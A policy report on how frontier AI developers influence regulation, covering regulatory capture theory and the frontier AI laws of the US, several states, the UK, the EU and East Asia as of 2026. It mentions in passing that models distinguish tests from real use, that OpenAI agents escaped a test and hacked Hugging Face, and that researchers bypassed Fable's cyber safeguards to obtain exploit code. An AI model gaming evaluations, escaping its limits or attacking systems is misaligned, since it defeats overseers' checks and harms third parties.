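# How AI Developers Influence National AI Regulation

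## Background: frontier AI, lobbying and regulatory capture

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and elsewhere are deciding what to require of these models by law, and the companies that train them are trying to influence those decisions. The companies lobby officials and spend money on elections. They also sign voluntary agreements with governments, advise them, and hire former public officials.

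### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI keeps advancing, so lawmakers who define it have to guess where the frontier will be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on the subject, defined frontier models as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. Nobody can reliably predict which models will have such capabilities, so a law based on this definition has to cover models before anyone has shown them to be dangerous. The white paper suggested identifying these models at first by the amount of computing power used to train them, but conceded that its definition was too imprecise for a statute. A company can therefore escape a law by getting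 the definition changed, without objecting to any of the law's duties.

AI developers, the companies that train frontier models, are few because developing these models is expensive. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. France has Mistral, and China has several, including DeepSeek. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

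Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Google also designs its own, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for both. Much of the developers' funding comes from larger technology companies. Microsoft has a big stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back many smaller AI companies.

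*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) groups developers, cloud companies and Nvidia as "Big AI". The term is useful for describing economic power, but it hides conflicts that matter when a bill is contested. A chip maker worries about export controls, for example, while an investor with stakes in fifty small companies may fear a rule that a large developer could easily tolerate.

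### What a regulator could require

The mildest requirement is that a developer publish a safety plan stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a plan in 2025. A legal duty to publish adds little paperwork for these companies, but a broken promise can then become a breach of the law. They may also benefit from the requirement. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, reports a former congressional staffer's view that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, because they then avoid new spending while their competitors have to reach the same level.

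A duty to report incidents is more awkward for a developer, since regulators, journalists and claimants' lawyers could use any report against it. The developer benefits mostly indirectly. It may learn from failures at rival companies, if the regulator shares them. Regulators benefit more, because without incident reports it is hard to tell how well any company's safety practices work.

A company that delays a model's release for more tests can lose customers to a less cautious rival, and a law that requires every rival to run the same tests before release reduces that disadvantage. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to support such a law, at least if it covers the developer's main competitors. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so the tests can miss dangerous abilities, and the company can still cite the passing result.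 In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who calls himself cautious about new regulation, considers a proposal that developers evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. He finds it practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

Liability rules make a developer pay for harm after its product has caused it. Victims can already sue under ordinary law, but it is unclear how well this works for AI. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the application's builder, the deployer and the user. Because the potential cost is open-ended, developers have a reason to contest how responsibility is divided. A law that puts the duties on the businesses deploying a model saves its developer a great deal of money. Liability also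 appeals to companies because it leaves them to decide how to build their products, without instructions from officials.

A licence is the strongest tool of the five. A company needs the government's permission to release a model, and perhaps even to train it. Anderljung and colleagues included licensing among their options but warned about overregulation. An official can refuse a developer's application, so licensing benefits companies that already hold a licence when others apply.

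People disagree about how much that benefit is worth in AI. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that talk of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training runs cost billions, presumably because the price already keeps newcomers out. That seems right for a start-up trying to train a frontier model from scratch. It is less convincing for companies slightly behind the leaders or those adapting a model someone else has given away, and a licensing regime would be most likely to slow down these competitors.

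### The vocabulary of influence

Lobbying means communicating with public officials to influence a law, policy or contract. Legal definitions are narrower and differ by country, so public registers may omit conversations that most people would call lobbying. In the United States, much of the lobbying over AI concerns preemption, the rule by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A company that dislikes several states' AI laws can lobby Congress to override them all at once.

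A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industries that government oversees. For example, Rishi Sunak, the UK prime minister until July 2024, took advisory roles with Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Many countries impose a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving office when a former official may not lobby or do certain other work.

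### Stigler's theory of regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the expense of the public. People usually trace the idea to a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase does not appear in Stigler's article.

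Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, industries buy regulation from political parties. He was arguing against the view that governments regulate to protect the public and that bad regulation is a lapse from that aim.

Stigler argued that an industry with political power would rather have the state keep new firms out than pay it a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. He also studied occupational licences, which he called an effective barrier to entry because practising without one is a crime.

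In Stigler's account, elected politicians go along with this because each favour matters far more to the industry than to any one voter. Oil import quotas, for example, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person at the time. Hardly anyone would study trade policy, let alone campaign, to save $25, but the refiners had a great deal at stake and good reason to organise. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody else, and the voters who mildly disliked each favour will not form a coalition to defend him. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the university's Stigler Center, traces this reasoning to Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action, and lists jobs in "the political afterlife" as one way an industry can reward politicians. Stigler conjectured that legislative leaders took much of their compensation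 outside politics, for example through business for their law firms.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck serving one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds for a truck serving two or more, which could compete with the train. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This does not quite show that the industry controlled its regulator, because the limits also reflected the interests of farmers and the condition of the roads, which Stigler used as a proxy for the general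 public's interest. His second test, on when states began to license various occupations, gave weaker results, as he acknowledged.

Later readers have mostly accepted Stigler's mechanism but doubted that it holds "as a rule". Another essay on ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in his article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version by Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed the theory further. In this version, a rule can do some good for health or safety and still favour big companies, because they absorb the cost of compliance more easily. A company can benefit from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its rivals more. For example, an established manufacturer can prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can, and the US banking reforms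 of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business.

AI developers meet this suspicion when they ask for regulation. In early December 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Critics on the right and left had objected to the idea months before. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argued that big business did not need to capture these regulations because it had originated them. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supported regulation but opposed having Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

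Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. A developer can therefore be accused of trying to keep out competitors if it supports a bill, and of dodging oversight if it opposes it. Companies also make such accusations against each other when it suits them. Wei and colleagues use a stricter test, under which capture occurs only when industry influence causes a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. This test still leaves room for disagreement, since their interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation.

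### Pressure, information and shared outlook

The kind of capture Stigler had in mind works through pressure. Companies meet officials, donate to campaigns and hold out the prospect of a job, and officials respond to these incentives.

Capture through information can occur even when officials have no incentive to favor the companies. An official who wants to write a good rule asks the people who understand the technology, and those people work for the companies. Without lying, they can choose which problems to discuss and which test results to release, and steer the discussion toward technical questions where outsiders are at a disadvantage. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics.

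The last form works through a shared outlook. Officials and executives may move in the same circles or recognize the same people as experts, and officials may come to see the industry's assumptions as common sense. Interviewees mentioned politicians who wanted to be near a "cool tech CEO" and executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 proposal that opposes a central AI regulator, argues that capture need not involve corruption. It also warns that lawyers, the healthcare industry and others whose livelihoods AI threatens might, like AI companies, try to use a regulator for their own ends.

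Of the 17 interviewees, 15 named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions officials consider, as a way the AI industry shapes policy. Thirteen named direct advocacy, seven named the status of industry figures, and only four named donations. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the largest AI election funds existed, so the low figure for donations may be out of date. Most interviewees did not think that capture had already happened in the United States.

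By contrast, Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The two most common kinds were framing public debate and evading or contentiously interpreting existing law, such as copyright and privacy law. But the count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and breaking copyright law does not in itself influence a regulator. The researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

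### The case for lobbying

A legislature that hasn't heard from anyone who has tested AI models will probably write bad rules for testing them. Despite their worries, Wei and colleagues call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", because it gives regulators expertise and a view of what companies are doing. But this expertise tends to come with self-serving advice. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. Their testimony mixed real expertise with points that suited the company.

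Lobbying also has legal protection. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the right to petition the government, for companies as well as citizens' groups. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made lobbyists disclose their activities, but only after reading it narrowly. Congress can require disclosure much more easily than it can ban lobbying. In Britain, the right to petition the Crown goes back to the Bill of Rights of 1689. These rights do not oblige officials to agree with a lobbyist or to hear one side more than another.

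### Why frontier AI is an unusual case

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Many regulated industries have secrets and well-paid lobbyists, but frontier AI meets all three conditions to an unusual degree.

Developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and protecting trade secrets. They also have internal models more capable than anything the public can use, and independent laboratories cannot afford to repeat their work. Governments could hire their own specialists, but Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, notes that regulators struggle to compete with private-sector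 pay. Developers cannot always predict what their own models will do, so officials who depend on them may be relying partly on guesses. The public has no obvious neutral judge to turn to either. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

Major laws also take years to draft and bring into force, while the best models improve from month to month. Legislators chose the computing-power threshold, for example, because more computing power in training meant a more capable model. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering, which a threshold based on training does not count. The slow pace of legislation gives companies a fair argument against detailed rules, but also a reason to delay them, since a rule postponed for two years may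 be out of date by the time it takes effect.

Many countries do not yet have rules for frontier AI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government is regulating it with laws written for other purposes and other industries. The railways and airlines in Stigler's account dealt with established regulators, but AI developers can try to influence whether a regulator is created and how its basic terms are defined. The 2023 white paper that defined frontier AI and proposed ways to regulate it had 24 authors, seven of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They wrote as individuals and argued that self-regulation would not be enough. Developers' own safety policies can also influence where regulation starts. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that documents such as Anthropic's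 safety policy and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 had in effect set the agenda for regulation.

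## How the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others regulate frontier AI

As of December 2026, frontier developers have binding duties in the European Union, California, China and South Korea, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Britain and Japan rely mostly on cooperation. The US federal government also describes its system as voluntary, although in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

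Several of these laws set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The usual thresholds are 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 (ten times as many).

| Place | Legal force | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary framework under an executive order | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Give officials access up to 30 days before release to partners | None for the framework | None for refusing, but the government has used export controls |
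| California | Binding since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Binding from January 2027 | Same two tiers as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
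| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | None | None specific to frontier models | Existing regulators, under existing laws | Only under existing laws |
| European Union | Binding since August 2025 | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation and copyright policy; for the largest models, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
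| China | Binding since 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing; content controls | Cyberspace Administration | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
| South Korea | Binding since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | At least 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
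| Japan | Statute without penalties | AI businesses in general | Cooperate with government policy | Government can investigate and advise | None |

### The US executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

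A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The law firm King & Spalding, in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, counts the 30 days back from public release, but the executive order's wording puts the review earlier, since companies often give selected partners a model before releasing it publicly.

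The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had revoked a mandatory Biden-era reporting rule on his first day back in office, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the new review to that rule. The White House accord of September 2026 is a separate set of voluntary promises.

Officials finished the framework in early August but have not published it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article citing people familiar with the framework, reports that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. The framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but might not affect Meta or Elon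 Musk's SpaceX. In early November the White House refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The federal approach has an advantage in cybersecurity. The NSA knows things about current attacks that no private tester does, and an early look at a model gives defenders time to patch the flaws the model can find. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also points out in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities anyway.

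### How the government withdrew Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

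The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on public models.

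Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

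The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was weak. Export rules let the department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied its order to all foreign nationals. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, raises the more basic problem that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export only if the company "releases" it. Fable users get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code.

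Commerce could argue that access amounts to release, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers. But the export rules do not treat sharing the executable version of ordinary software with a foreigner as an export, even though people can reverse-engineer it. One lawsuit challenged the directive on 23 June, but the controls lasted only 18 days, which gave the courts little time to settle the question.

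### The argument that this is licensing in practice

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had asked for the change. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Lutnick similarly wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

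Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence, because the government sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. A company may refuse a request, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged after a release.

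The administration rejects this description. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Legally the official has a point, because no federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system created without such a statute.

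What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July can fairly be called licensing. The term would exaggerate the limits on Nvidia, which can release an open-weight model without any review. It is hard to say how much freedom the companies that the framework does cover have in December, because outsiders cannot read the rules.

The secrecy is also the main reason to distrust the system. Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Officials could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The James Madison Institute, which opposes government vetting, worries that officials could demand concessions in return for approval and use them to restrict speech. Transformer's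 *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of its models, and suggests that the feud explains the June order better than the security risk does.

Technical staff may not be much of a check on political decisions. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the framework, while open-source developers mostly have not. A system like this makes good relations with the White House unusually valuable to a developer, because a friendly official could speed up its release or delay a rival's without any change in the law.

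Other critics worry more about delay. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE, warns that limits on model releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

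Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report's contents include the model's intended uses and a way to contact the developer, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a framework that explains how they test for and address such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

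Some of the duties concern events the public would not otherwise hear about. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that developers must send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The risk assessments also cover models that a large developer uses only internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

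In California, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company fails to follow it. State officials do not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. This approach lets safety practices change as quickly as the technology and gives outsiders a written commitment to check the company against. But a developer can limit its exposure to penalties by promising little. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the large category, so a company racing a competitor might decide to pay it.

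New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its definitions now match California's, including the 10^26 threshold, as MultiState explains in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In an earlier version, the threshold also required computing costs above $100 million.

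New York will be stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. The Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements, but private citizens cannot sue under the act. Morrison Foerster, in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but wrote before the legislature passed the final text.

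Companies that operate nationwide complain that they could face 50 different state AI laws. New York copied California's definitions, which weakens that complaint for the two states' frontier AI laws. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*, New York's new office can also accept federal rules in place of the state's own incident reporting. A company might therefore be able to file one report if Congress or a federal agency creates a suitable standard.

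As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI laws in general. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025 that relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt since then, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they see some chance of a federal standard.

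### The United Kingdom

British policy still follows a white paper that Rishi Sunak's government published in March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It proposed no new regulator and no new duties for developers. The data protection regulator can act if a developer misuses personal data, and the financial regulator can act if a bank's chatbot misleads customers, but no regulator is responsible for the underlying AI model.

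The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, fills part of the gap. Its researchers test frontier models, sometimes before release, under agreements with the developers. For example, they worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The institute cannot require developers to provide models for testing or block a release.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the departments responsible for AI. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved its main work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). These changes placed no new legal duty on developers.

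Supporters of the British approach can argue that a company will show more to a tester who cannot punish it. The institute has also built technical expertise that most governments lack, without waiting years for a statute. Sector regulators probably understand medicine or banking better than a new AI regulator would.

But voluntary access lasts only as long as the company allows it, and it may now also depend on the US government. The June order barred foreign nationals everywhere, which as written included British testers. Conner returned to the subject in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (2026) includes the question of whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

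In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The incident raised further questions about the lack of binding rules. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to ask what reporting rules applied to such incidents. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new law.

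### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025 the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. The developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model falls into the Act's higher tier.

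The Act reserves that tier for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models trained with less. Developers in this tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

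The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so companies look to a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. It also agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time it releases a model. The deadline for first reporting an incident ranges from two days, if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

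The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can also demand access to a model and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw it. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules until 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

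Even with this law, the Commission has relied on cooperation. PPC Land reported that on 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Its enforcement powers took effect two months later, and it can now fine a developer that refuses access.

The European system is more predictable than the American order of 12 June. A company can read its duties in advance and challenge a decision in court, and every developer above the threshold has the same obligations. The prospect of a large fine also gives the Commission some leverage over companies that a $1 million penalty would not deter.

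Legislators had to fix many of the Act's details too early. The threshold of 10^25 operations covered very few models when they agreed on it, but it now covers models well behind the frontier, whose developers must pay to comply. Developers can also release their models later in Europe, or not at all. The Act's duties mostly concern models on the market, so they may not cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally, whereas California's risk assessments would.

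### China, South Korea and Japan

China comes closest to requiring permission in advance, at least for services open to the public. Under rules from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, oversees the process and can have a service suspended. This lets the state stop a harmful product before it is widely used. However, the rules also require companies to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns political content, so the state also uses the process for censorship. The rules do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public.

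South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines support for the industry with safety duties. Developers of the most capable models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for monitoring incidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country whom officials can contact. A single national law spares developers from dealing with different state rules, as they must in the United States. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any, so fines pose little financial threat to a large developer.

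Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and adoption. The act requires businesses to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice. A company that values its reputation or its relationship with the government may well follow that advice, but a foreign developer with little business in Japan could ignore it. Officials can also rely on existing laws for many harms.

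## What AI developers ask governments for, and where they disagree

Most large AI companies want one national law to replace state laws, but they disagree about what it should require. Anthropic wants the US government to be able to stop a model's release and, more recently, its training. Nvidia and Meta would leave safety largely to each company. OpenAI has changed its position more than once since 2023.

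### Federal preemption and liability

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI policy. In March, OpenAI, Google and the investor Andreessen Horowitz all submitted comments asking for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. It suggested giving developers relief from those bills if they voluntarily shared models and knowledge with the federal government. Under this plan companies would have escaped state duties without taking on any binding federal ones.

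The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also called for a single federal law that December. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry usually argues that 50 different regimes would slow development and give China an edge. Andreessen Horowitz would still let states punish harmful uses of AI, but wants Congress alone to regulate how companies develop models.

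Anthropic publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to override state rules without replacing them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states could exceed (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Anthropic hasn't been entirely consistent about this, since a month earlier it had been showing lawmakers a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws.

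On liability, Google told the White House in 2025 that the business deploying a model is often better placed than its developer to understand and manage the risks. That is plausible for a recruitment tool, but much less so for a model that helps someone hack a hospital, since only the developer could have trained it to refuse. Andreessen Horowitz similarly wants punishment to fall on people who use AI to cause harm. Parekh notes that Amodei, by contrast, argues that a developer's compliance with regulation should not shield it from lawsuits.

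### Mandatory transparency

The companies agree most on transparency. Anthropic supported the California and New York laws on frontier AI and a similar bill in Illinois. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company had not asked for more at the time because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work.

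Andreessen Horowitz proposed a national transparency standard in December 2025, covering basic facts about each model. Google accepts some disclosure but warned the White House against rules that would expose trade secrets or help people get around safeguards. OpenAI asked California in 2025 to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency.

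Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, complaining that other parts would harm innovation. Microsoft signed the whole code, and Meta signed none of it. xAI also sued California over a law that makes developers publish information about their training data.

### Licensing and testing before release

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and asked senators not to burden start-ups or open-source projects. Nine days later, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, proposed licensing the most capable models and the data centres that run them, which only Microsoft and a few other companies own.

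OpenAI's submission to the White House two years later offered only voluntary cooperation. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. OpenAI argued that this lead was shrinking, citing the strong and cheap model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released. Altman's change of position could be explained by this competition from China or by OpenAI's own changed situation. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, so a licensing requirement would mainly have slowed its rivals, but by 2025 it had close competitors and a White House that disliked AI regulation.

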